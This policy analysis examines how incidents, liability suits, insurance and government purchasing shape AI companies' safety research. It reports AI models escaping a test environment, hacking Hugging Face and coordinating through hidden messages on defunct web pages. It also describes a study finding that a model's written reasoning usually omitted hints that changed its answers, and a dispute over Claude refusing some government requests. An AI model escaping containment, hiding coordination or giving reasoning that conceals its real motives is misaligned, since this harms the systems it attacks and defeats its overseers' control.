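The largest visible shift of resources towards safety followed accidents, and no regulator ordered it. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and other models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, from Tom's Hardware, describes how the models worked together and left one another messages on defunct web pages. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

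Anthropic reassigned about 150 engineers in response. It also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, as it explained in an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Axios reported that OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run of that type until late August.

California's SB 53 was in force at the time of the Hugging Face attack, but it's not clear that the attack counted as a "critical safety incident". Three of the four types of incident in the law require death, injury or a catastrophe. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and lawyers could argue about whether the attack met that description. The law's duties on internal use fit the attack better, since it happened during a company's own tests, but they did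 not prevent it.

The effect of the European rules will be hard to separate from the effects of other events in the preceding weeks. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois' governor signed SB 315 on 6 July. The attack took place on 11–13 July, OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its models were probably responsible, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. An event study centred on 2 August would find a sudden rise in safety work, and researchers could easily attribute it to the threat of fines rather than to the attack or the Illinois law.

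The timing and content of the response suggest that the incidents prompted it. Both companies changed the activities that had gone wrong, and they had known for two years when the Commission's new powers would begin. But the possible causes are hard to separate entirely, because a company that had just had an accident would expect more attention from a regulator with new powers, as well as lawsuits and worried customers. A developer with the same European duties and no accident would be an imperfect comparison, because its engineers read the same reports. After the radiation accidents, scanner makers with no connection to them also changed their research.

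It is also unclear how much of the response was research. Some of the engineers may have been looking for new ways to contain a model that searches for weaknesses, but others may have been repairing test environments with standard security methods, which is safety practice rather than research. The incidents also interrupted some safety testing, because Anthropic temporarily halted outside cybersecurity evaluations.

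Accidents also prompt new laws, which makes it even harder to tell cause from effect. Tom's Hardware reports that Congress is working on a requirement for a kill switch in the most powerful models, and that Anthropic has been lobbying for its own bill. Under that bill, independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine developers and their models. If an evaluator found a risk of catastrophe, the department would take the evidence to a federal judge, who could block the model's release.

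The power to block a release could create much stronger demand for safety research than current American penalties do. If a model would earn $10 million a day, a 30-day delay would cost its developer $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum penalty for one violation. The developer would have good reason to fund research that could settle an evaluator's doubts before the release date. It might also look for a lenient evaluator, because Anthropic's bill would let developers pay evaluators as long as the payment did not affect their independence.

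## Lawsuits, insurers and the safety work of AI companies

Anthropic's bill would let a judge block a dangerous model before its release, but a lawsuit usually comes after someone has been hurt, so it influences developers mainly by making them fear further lawsuits. By December 2026, families, a school district and several governments had brought more than 80 lawsuits against OpenAI alone over deaths, injuries or unsafe testing. No court appears to have decided after a trial whether a chatbot's maker is liable for a user's death, so companies are responding to a risk of unknown size.

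### The law in December 2026

Most American claims for injury fall under state tort law, which judges develop case by case. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that an AI developer already owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk. To decide whether the developer met that duty, courts look at what careful companies in the industry do. They also treat breach of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence, though compliance is usually not a complete defence. The Californian and New York rules for large developers could therefore matter more in private lawsuits than their modest fines suggest.

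Under strict product liability, an injured person has to show that a product was defective but does not have to show that its maker was careless. This rule applies only to products, and van der Merwe and colleagues found that courts had mostly declined to treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical object.

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim to proceed against Character Technologies, whose Character.AI app lets people talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia had sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the judge treated the app as a product because the complaint concerned its design. She was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. Mondaq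 describes the product question as still open after the ruling. Both descriptions are defensible because the judge was deciding only whether the case could continue, and the parties settled before either side had to prove its case.

Google also failed to get out of the case. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress was dismissed. The judge thought the allegations supported Garcia's theory that Google had "substantially participated" in building its models into the app, which Google denies. If other courts reason the same way, an upstream provider that helps a customer design a product could share liability for it. Congress made a similar distinction in 1998, when it protected suppliers of implant materials only if they stayed out of the design. This distinction gives a provider some reason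 to avoid getting involved in its customers' safety problems.

OpenAI maintains that ChatGPT is a service. It has argued this in the San Francisco state court and in a California federal court over a school shooting in Canada. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that the company made the same argument in a Florida federal court over a shooting at Florida State University. If OpenAI wins this argument, plaintiffs will have to prove negligence, and a company that matches its competitors' precautions will be fairly safe from liability.

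The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law, so no court has yet used the new rules. People can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property or lost private data. A court can presume a defect if the technology's complexity makes the defect excessively hard to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. It can also presume a defect if a company withholds evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose.

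The European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have made negligence claims easier by letting courts presume, in some cases, that a company's carelessness had caused what the AI system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Negligence claims over AI therefore still depend on each country's own law.

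US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let individuals, states and the federal government sue over defective designs. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

Since January 2026, defendants in California cannot escape liability by arguing that an AI system acted on its own. A separate California law lets people sue the operators of companion chatbots for at least $1,000 per violation. It also requires operators to report each year, from July 2027, on how they respond to suicidal users, and to measure suicidal thoughts with evidence-based methods. The measurement requirement might create a little demand for research, since few such methods were designed for conversations with a chatbot.

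### Two companies under pressure

The chatbot lawsuits are the best available test of whether liability changes what AI companies do. The table lists the legal events alongside other pressures and the steps that Character.AI and OpenAI took.

| Date | Company | Lawsuits and other pressures | Company's step |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI | Garcia sues | Announces changes to its model for minors and reminders about time spent |
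| December 2024 | Character.AI | Two Texas families sue, and the state's attorney general opens an investigation | Announces a separate model for teenagers |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | Garcia's case against its competitor is under way | Publishes research on emotional use of ChatGPT |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Users complain that GPT-4o flatters them | Withdraws the update |
| Early August 2025 | OpenAI | Press reports describe users' delusions | Adds reminders to take breaks |
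| 26 August 2025 | OpenAI | The parents of Adam Raine sue | Lists planned safeguards the same day |
| September 2025 | Both | The Federal Trade Commission demands information from seven companies, and parents testify in the Senate | OpenAI adds parental controls |
| October 2025 | Both | California enacts its companion chatbot law, and senators propose to ban companion chatbots for minors | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors; OpenAI publishes figures on users in distress |
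| December 2025 | OpenAI | Seven more suits have arrived the previous month | Offers research grants on AI and mental health |
| January 2026 | Character.AI | The company and Google agree to settle with Garcia and others | |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | A California judge groups 12 cases together | Withdraws GPT-4o from ChatGPT |

In the months between Setzer's death and Garcia's lawsuit, Character.AI hired a head of trust and safety and began showing a crisis line to users who mentioned suicide. It took its most drastic step a year after the suit, announcing on 29 October 2025 that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat. Australia's eSafety Commissioner records that the ban took effect on 25 November. It affected roughly two million people, about a tenth of the app's 20 million monthly users.

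In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), the company mentioned news reports and questions from regulators but did not give the lawsuits as its reason. This is weak evidence about its motives, because a company with several cases pending has good reason not to say that a lawsuit forced it to fix its product. Still, the statement fits the dates, since California had enacted its law about two weeks earlier and the senators had introduced their bill the day before.

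Garcia's case ended without a judgment. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that a filing of 7 January 2026 disclosed a settlement. The defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and the terms were not immediately available. Other companies therefore could not learn what such a death might cost them or which safeguards would have been enough.

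The Raine case has lasted longer. Adam Raine, who was 16, died in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT about suicide. His parents' complaint includes claims of strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that on the day they sued, OpenAI published a post about improving how it blocked harmful content and making emergency services easier to reach. OpenAI had probably planned at least some of these measures earlier, since they would be hard to design in a day, but it may also have known that the suit was coming.

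In *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, Thubron attributes several later changes to the Raine lawsuit, including a rule that ChatGPT would not discuss suicide with minors. He adds that OpenAI relaxed some of its mental health restrictions a month later. In court, the company argued that Raine had broken its terms of service, which forbid users to ask for advice about self-harm, a defence that requires no safety research.

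The number of cases kept growing, and by December 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco was handling 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a federal judge had also let a separate suit, over a man who killed his mother and himself, proceed.

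Meta announced similar changes to its chatbots although no family had brought a prominent suit over a suicide linked to them. In August 2025 Reuters revealed that the company's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Within about two weeks Meta said it would train the chatbots to avoid romance, suicide and self-harm with teenagers, and in October it announced parental controls. Bad publicity and angry senators seem to have been enough to bring this about. But Meta was already facing thousands of claims that its social networks had harmed teenagers, and its lawyers could see that the chatbot story might lead to more. A company can therefore act before it is sued over its own chatbot, but it is unclear how much of Meta's response came from fear of liability and how much from press coverage.

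### Whether the suits paid for research

Most of the changes, including parental controls, age checks, reminders and crisis lines, applied methods that other services already used. Character.AI's ban resembles DuPont's withdrawal from the implant market. Character.AI reduced its legal risk by no longer serving the people most likely to be harmed. The ban may well have protected teenagers, but it didn't require anyone to discover how to make open-ended conversations safe for them.

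Along with the ban, Character.AI said it would set up and fund an independent non-profit, the AI Safety Lab, to research the safety of AI entertainment (MLex, 2025). The company didn't disclose how much it would pay (eWeek, *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*). At the time it expected to end the year with annualized revenue of about $50 million, so the sum is unlikely to have been large.

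Some of OpenAI's other research predates the Raine suit. In March 2025 the company and the MIT Media Lab published two studies of emotional dependence on ChatGPT. One study had nearly 1,000 people use the chatbot for four weeks and randomly assigned them a type of conversation and either voice or text. People who used it more each day reported more loneliness and more dependence, but they chose how much to use it, so this does not show that heavy use made them lonely. The studies came out five months after Garcia sued Character.AI, a rather short time to design, run and write up a trial, so commercial curiosity or general concern may explain them better than legal pressure does.

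In October 2025, two months after the Raines sued, OpenAI published an estimate that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, or about 1.2 million people a week based on the 800 million weekly users it claimed at the time. It had worked with more than 170 clinicians to define good and bad answers, and said that bad answers in its tests had fallen by 65–80%. It also added emotional reliance to the problems it tests for before each release. Measuring emotional reliance required new definitions and tests, so at least part of this work was research. However, OpenAI judged its own results, and outsiders could not repeat the measurements.

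In December 2025 it offered up to $2 million in grants for outside research on AI and mental health. This is the clearest public case of an AI company paying for research on the harm it was being sued over. The amount is small next to the $36.3 million in Britain's Alignment Project.

The research covers much the same subjects as the legal claims. OpenAI and Character.AI paid for work on minors, distress and dependence, and nothing in their announcements suggests that the suits led to more research on other subjects, such as controlling very capable models. A topic comparison like the one that could test the effect of European privacy law might also work here. An analyst could compare papers on emotional dependence with papers on other chatbot faults, such as false statements, before and after October 2024, at companies with and without consumer chatbots. But press coverage of the deaths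 would have increased interest in the same topics at the same time, so the comparison would measure the combined effect of the deaths, the coverage and the suits.

### What insurers have done

Insurers responded to AI mainly by limiting what they would cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional clauses in January 2026 that exclude injuries and losses arising from generative AI from general business policies. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one source put the figure much lower. Even $300 million would cover only a small part of the losses from a catastrophe.

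Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering a policy through Lloyd's of London that pays when, for example, a customer's chatbot performs much worse than it did in Armilla's initial assessment. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, links its cover to a standard called AIUC-1. To be certified under it, a business must let testers attack its AI system, and it must repeat the tests regularly to stay certified.

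These insurance policies reward testing, but mostly with existing methods. They mainly serve businesses that sell or use AI products, not the developers of the largest models. A business that fails the test can add a filter or restrict what its chatbot discusses, which is cheaper than research. No insurer appears to have reported that its requirements led a developer to pay for a new safety method.

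Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, expect this to continue. They base their argument on more than two decades of insurance against cyberattacks, in which insurers met four difficulties:

- Companies concealed most attacks, so insurers had little data on how often they happened or what they cost. Old data also went out of date as attackers changed their methods. After an unexpected surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many premiums.
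- Insurers judged a customer's security from long questionnaires that missed technical details. They hesitated to inspect more closely for fear of losing the customer to a competitor. Premiums therefore depended mostly on revenue and industry, and a company that improved its security often paid no less.
- Nobody had good evidence about which precautions worked best, so insurers didn't know what to demand.
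- One attack on a common supplier such as Amazon Web Services could hurt thousands of customers at once. Insurers limited their cover for that reason.

Schwarcz and Wolff think all four problems will be at least as serious for many AI risks. Insurers would then help customers reduce their legal exposure, perhaps with lawyers and symbolic safeguards, without making the AI systems much safer. They make an exception for risks like self-driving car crashes, which are visible and frequent enough for insurers to count.

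Insurers have paid for safety research in that kind of market. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which designs crash tests and publishes the results, and carmakers redesign vehicles to do well in the tests. This shows that insurers can do more than shift costs around. But it depends on the conditions that Schwarcz and Wolff describe, since the institute can check its tests against a vast number of ordinary accidents. Insurers might do similar work on chatbots' bad advice once enough claims accumulate, but no comparable record could guide them on a model that escapes human control.

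Trout, who favours compulsory insurance, would answer that insurers examined cyber risk only lightly because customers could go elsewhere. If every developer had to buy substantial cover, insurers could insist on close inspection. That would deal with the second difficulty, provided that insurers did not compete by being lenient, but insurers would still not know which precautions work.

The exclusions may also harm safety less than they seem to. The company remains liable, and a wealthy developer with no insurance has more reason to take care than one whose premium does not depend on its safety. The exclusions harm victims most, because the company responsible may be unable to pay them.

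### Proposals to make liability stronger

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has made the most ambitious proposal. He argues that training and releasing advanced AI is dangerous enough for strict liability, and that courts should award punitive damages for near misses to cover what he calls uninsurable risk, the risk of harm that no company could pay for and no insurer would cover. He would also set higher awards when preventing the small accident would have done most to prevent the large one, which partly answers the worry that companies would rely on cheap filters that stop only near misses.

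Courts would have trouble awarding such sums. American law usually reserves punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of more than nine times the actual damages would be constitutional. In the earlier example of a company worth $800 billion, each near miss had to add $210 billion in punitive damages for the company to take full account of the catastrophe. If a near miss did $1 billion of harm, a court limited to nine times that amount could add only $9 billion, about 4% of what was needed. Over 20 near misses this comes to $180 billion, and the company would spend about $2.1 billion on safety instead of the full $6.1 billion. Weil's supporters could cite an older Supreme Court ruling that let a jury consider harm that might have happened, but no court has applied that reasoning to a hypothetical catastrophe.

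In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, written after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Porcaro (2026) proposes strict liability for the most capable AI models. American courts already impose it on "ultrahazardous" activities such as blasting with dynamite, which remain seriously dangerous even if everyone takes care. He argues that the most capable models fit this description because their safeguards will always be imperfect. Both the host and the user of a model would be liable for what it did. Juries would no longer have to use the latest research to decide what reasonable care requires, and large damages might encourage companies to develop better safeguards.

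Porcaro acknowledges that judges have traditionally used this rule for physical harm, whereas the models that attacked Hugging Face took data. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that courts are reluctant to classify more activities as ultrahazardous and usually stop applying the rule once the dangerous object has left its owner's control. This last limit would protect a developer that had published its model's weights for anyone to download, but it matters less for a model running on its developer's own servers, and still less for one in an internal test.

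Van der Merwe and colleagues give tort law "an important, albeit subsidiary, role". They think it can fill the gap until proper regulation exists and support regulation afterwards. Their reasons are that courts can judge new precautions case by case, and that companies may find it harder to influence many courts than one agency. One of their hypothetical cases, from 2024, is fairly similar to the later Hugging Face attack. Researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, which escapes from the test environment and damages machines around the world. They thought the developer could plausibly have to pay under existing negligence law.

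Van der Merwe and colleagues would probably choose regulation over tort law if forced to pick one. They accept that tort law does little about harms that victims cannot trace to AI or that injure no one in particular. Cases can also take years, and most settle, as Garcia's did, so judges get few chances to say what careful AI development involves.

Schwarcz and Wolff go further and welcome California's decision to require reports instead of expanding liability. But the two policies can work well together. Public accident reports would give insurers the kind of data they lacked for cyberattacks, and the device studies suggest that these reports would also help injured people sue.

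### When findings become evidence

A company that looks for dangers creates a record of what it knew. In the suits against OpenAI, plaintiffs have repeatedly used the company's own safety work and promises against it:

- OpenAI's safety system flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar for conversations about armed violence, and the company closed it in June 2025. In February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. The plaintiffs in 41 suits say that two employees had recommended contacting the police, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). OpenAI replies that the case didn't meet its threshold for a report and that it had no legal duty to make one.
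- Eight state attorneys general sued in October 2026, mainly over claims that the products were safe. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the complaints cite what OpenAI itself disclosed about the Hugging Face attack. They also cite its unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research.
- The parents of Bowen Wan, who died after she stopped taking epilepsy medicine, rely on the Model Spec, the public document in which OpenAI describes how its models should behave. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* explains their argument that OpenAI made copyright a firm limit but let users override its guidance on medical advice.

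In November 2026 California's attorney general also sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which he called one of 80 known incidents, according to tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*. OpenAI replied that it had acted thoroughly and openly to understand the problem, and that the suit singled it out for something all the major laboratories face. A competitor could conclude that it is safer to disclose less. The use of the computing pledge and the penalties for breaking a published framework also give companies a reason to keep their plans for safety research vague.

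Liability encourages a company to look for flaws it can fix, but may discourage it from studying those it can't. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a $1 million study has a 20% chance of finding a serious flaw that would cost the company $50 million in damages if it went undetected. If the company could fix the flaw for $10 million, the study would save it $40 million one time in five, or $8 million on average. Now suppose that nobody knows how to fix the flaw and the company would keep selling the product anyway. Proof that the company knew about the flaw might raise the damages to $80 million. The study would then add $6 million to its expected legal costs, giving management a financial reason to cancel it.

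Publishing research can also make a whole industry more liable. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a developer usually escapes liability for unforeseeable misuse, and that warnings from experts and companies make misuse easier to foresee. In many states, a plaintiff who claims a product's design is defective must show that a safer design was feasible. If researchers publish one, every company that fails to adopt it becomes easier to sue. A company that has already adopted it might welcome this.

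However, avoiding tests is risky, because a jury can find a company negligent for failing to test. The families suing OpenAI make this accusation. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) points out that even a company that eventually wins may have to give the other side its internal tests and risk assessments during pre-trial discovery. Discovery can also reveal hidden research. In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, OpenAI has asked the judge to keep the full account history sealed, while the publisher of the Wall Street Journal wants the court records opened.

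There seems to be no documented case of an AI developer cancelling or hiding a safety study because of liability. This is only mildly reassuring, since a successful cover-up would leave nothing to document. The closest evidence comes from other technology businesses. Schwarcz and Wolff report that lawyers who oversee investigations of cyberattacks sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, because the record might come up in a later lawsuit. In 2025, current and former Meta employees told Congress that company lawyers had restricted research on how virtual reality affected children, a claim Meta denied.

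OpenAI's behaviour is evidence on the other side. It published its estimate of suicidal conversations while the Raine case was pending, and in August 2026 it released a technical report on the Hugging Face attack while facing dozens of suits. It may have expected the facts about the attack to come out anyway, since Hugging Face had already disclosed it and gone to the FBI.

A safe harbour protects a company from some of the legal consequences if it investigates or reports a danger. American evidence law contains a limited one. In federal court, an injured person generally cannot use a company's later repairs to prove that it was negligent or that its product was defective. California's courts apply a similar rule to negligence claims but not to strict product liability claims, and the coordinated ChatGPT cases in California include strict liability claims. If ChatGPT counts as a product,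 the families' lawyers may be able to use the safeguards OpenAI added later as evidence that a safer design was possible earlier.

A Texas AI law in force since January 2026 gives a company a defence if it discovers a violation through its own testing, including deliberate attacks on its system. The defence applies only to suits brought by the state's attorney general under that law, so it would not affect a bereaved family's claim. In 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a federal bill to protect developers from some suits over professionals' use of AI if the developers published their models' specifications and test results. There is no evidence yet of how either measure affects safety research, because the Texas law is less than a year old and the federal bill has not passed.

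Medicine has longer experience with confidential safety reporting. Since 2005, American hospitals have been able to send error reports to specialised safety organisations, and patients' lawyers generally cannot obtain those reports. A federal review in 2019 found that more than half of general hospitals took part and that nearly all of these considered it valuable, but this does not show that patients became safer. Such confidentiality can also deprive plaintiffs of evidence. The Tumbler Ridge families, for example, could not have made the same case if the law had kept OpenAI's internal reviews secret.

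## Governments as buyers of AI systems and safety research

A government that buys an AI system can ask for evidence of safety beforehand and refuse to pay without it, whereas the families suing OpenAI can obtain its internal reviews only after someone has been hurt. Three kinds of government purchase could lead to safety research: AI systems bought with conditions attached, testing, and the research itself.

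### How much governments spend

The table lists some of the main programmes. A contract gives the government something for its own use, while a grant does not.

| What the money pays for | Programme | Size | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems | US Defense Department agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (2025) | Up to $200 million each | Contracts |
| AI systems | Chatbots for US civilian agencies (2025) | $1 or less per agency | Contracts |
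| Testing | UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year | Mostly the government's own staff |
| Testing | EU AI Office's tender for technical help with AI safety (2025) | €9.08 million | Contracts |
| Research | Safeguarded AI (UK) | £59 million over several years | Closer to grants |
| Research | Alignment Project (UK) | More than $36.3 million, including company donations | Grants |
| Research | DARPA programmes on reliable AI (US) | No separate total | Mostly contracts |

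These sums are small for the largest developers. Anthropic's agreement with the Defense Department, now called the Department of War, was worth at most $100 million a year over two years. That was about 2% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in August 2025, which the company put at more than $5 billion. Reuters, citing a source, reported that annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, of which $100 million would be about 0.15%.

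The government's real share is probably higher, because some purchases are secret and others are hard to trace. Russell Vought, director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), explains in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) that agencies often buy a model through a reseller or as part of other software. Even so, the government is losing bargaining power as its share shrinks. A company that would have met a condition to keep 2% of its revenue may not do so to keep a fraction of 1%.

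OpenAI and Anthropic offered their chatbots to civilian agencies for $1 per agency for a year, and Google charged 47 cents. The companies presumably hoped for larger sales later, or thought that government use would impress other customers.

The military agreements offered a clearer prospect of later sales. They were for prototypes, and if a prototype succeeds, the department can place a production order without holding a second competition. Prospects like this have led contractors to spend their own money on research. But these agreements were for AI that could do military tasks, so any guaranteed demand was mainly for capability.

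### What a supplier must show

In a letter to its purchasing staff, the Department of Energy (2026) traces the current federal rules to two OMB memoranda of 3 April 2025, which replaced those of the Biden administration. The first, M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI. Before an agency uses AI for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety, it must test the system and assess its likely impact. It must then monitor the system and keep people able to intervene. Under the second, M-25-22, which covers purchasing, agencies are to avoid depending on one supplier and to stop suppliers from training models on private government data without permission.

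Vought's memorandum of December 2025 added rules for large language models to implement President Trump's order on "Preventing Woke AI", which requires models the government buys to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. An agency must ask the supplier for its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its tests, guidance for users, and a way for users to complain. The agency can ask for more, such as the results of bias tests or a list of changes made to satisfy a foreign regulator, but should avoid demanding the model's weights. If a supplier refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The memorandum exempts national security systems and expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

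The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of many agencies, turned some of these ideas into a contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert by the law firm Wiley, explains that the clause applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes into or comes out of the model.

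The table lists the main safety-related duties in the OMB memorandum and the GSA clause, along with what a supplier could do to meet them. The entries in the last column are judgments.

| Duty | What would probably be enough |
|---|---|
| Describe the model, its risks and its test results (OMB) | The documents that large developers already publish |
| Supply bias tests if the agency asks (OMB) | Existing tests that compare answers to paired political questions |
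| Make the model accurate and open about uncertainty (GSA) | "Reasonable efforts", with no required score |
| Let people oversee, interrupt and trace the model's work (GSA) | Ordinary controls and a summary of recorded steps |
| Report a material weakening of the safeguards within seven days (GSA) | Existing tests on each new version |
| Check subcontractors that handle government data (GSA) | Signed statements and existing audit papers |

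None of these duties clearly requires new research. The duty to be accurate comes closest, because no developer can make a language model reliably truthful, or reliably aware of what it doesn't know. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* reports that the earlier June draft would have required suppliers to ensure that the model was truthful and neutral. After companies objected, GSA asked only for reasonable efforts. A duty to ensure truthfulness might have prompted research, but suppliers might equally have refused to bid, or signed and hoped that nobody would enforce it.

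GSA's rule on tracing a model's work also avoids a research problem. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, the supplier must summarize the steps the system records but need not explain the model's internal reasoning. The recorded steps can differ considerably from that reasoning. In 2025 Anthropic researchers added hints to test questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. An official who read a summary of that written reasoning would usually have missed the real reason for the answer. A contract that required the real reason would create demand for interpretability research, but probably no supplier could honestly sign one today.

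*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes a term that lets the government run automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government". The government can also suspend use of the model at any time. GSA could therefore publish a safety test that every current model fails and prefer the first supplier to pass it. Because the clause doesn't commit GSA to doing this, companies have no reason to prepare for such a test.

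A more demanding requirement applies to weapons. Vought's memorandum lists Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, among the separate rules for national security. The directive, revised in 2023, requires testing to show that a weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. Engineers can test a missile defence system reasonably well because it recognises a limited set of targets. Nobody has a reliable method for testing a general AI model, which could face situations that no tester imagined. If the department applied the rule strictly, a company selling a model for use in autonomous weapons would have to do research first.

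### Anthropic and the Department of War

The department's dispute with Anthropic was partly about this purpose. Anthropic was the first leading developer to put its models on classified government networks. It had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still barred them from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the main dates from the later court opinion. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove the company from the government's supply chain.

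On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a significant supply chain risk. The department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the order also barred contractors from using the products in work for the department. Anthropic therefore stood to lose much more than a $200 million agreement, because a defence contractor might stop using Claude altogether rather than only in that work.

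Within a day of the announcement, OpenAI said it had reached an agreement with the department. The company accepted all lawful uses but said the contract and its own technical safeguards still prevented mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Whether or not those terms work in practice, the department had another supplier ready, which weakened Anthropic's bargaining position.

Each side had a safety argument. Anthropic thought current models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a person involved, and that large-scale AI surveillance threatened Americans' privacy. The department worried that Claude might refuse a lawful order at a critical moment. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary favourable to the department, mentions evidence in the court record that Claude had refused some government requests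 involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. The two sides had also disagreed about whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation.

Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached different results under different laws:

- In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026. The law before her defined a supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and she found that openly enforcing the limits in a contract was neither.
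- In Washington, the federal appeals court known as the D.C. Circuit ruled for the department on 25 September, by two votes to one. The 2018 law in that case covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product's design or operation. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation in this sense, even without any bad intent.

The majority also rejected Anthropic's claim that the government had punished it for its views on AI policy. The judges thought the department had excluded the company because it would not accept an essential contract term. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her view that contractors would now have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk "being designated a national security threat". She thought Congress had meant to stop foreign sabotage, not to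 penalise an American company that was open about its restrictions.

In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. No later decision appears to be public, so the exclusion may not last.

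The case shows that a buyer can use its power to ask for fewer restrictions. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials argue that developers will hesitate to build safeguards if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" can lead to exclusion. Their argument is plausible, particularly for safeguards trained into a model, because the court treated that training as the source of the risk. But it is a prediction made in support of Anthropic's request for a rehearing. Nobody has yet shown that a developer cancelled or changed any safety research because of the dispute.

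Government purchasing could also encourage safety research. The department's main complaint was that it couldn't predict when Claude would refuse a request. It could have removed that uncertainty by insisting on fewer safeguards or by paying for predictable ones. Predictable safeguards would have required research, because a developer cannot list in advance every request that a model will refuse. The department chose fewer safeguards, which was cheaper and gave it more freedom.

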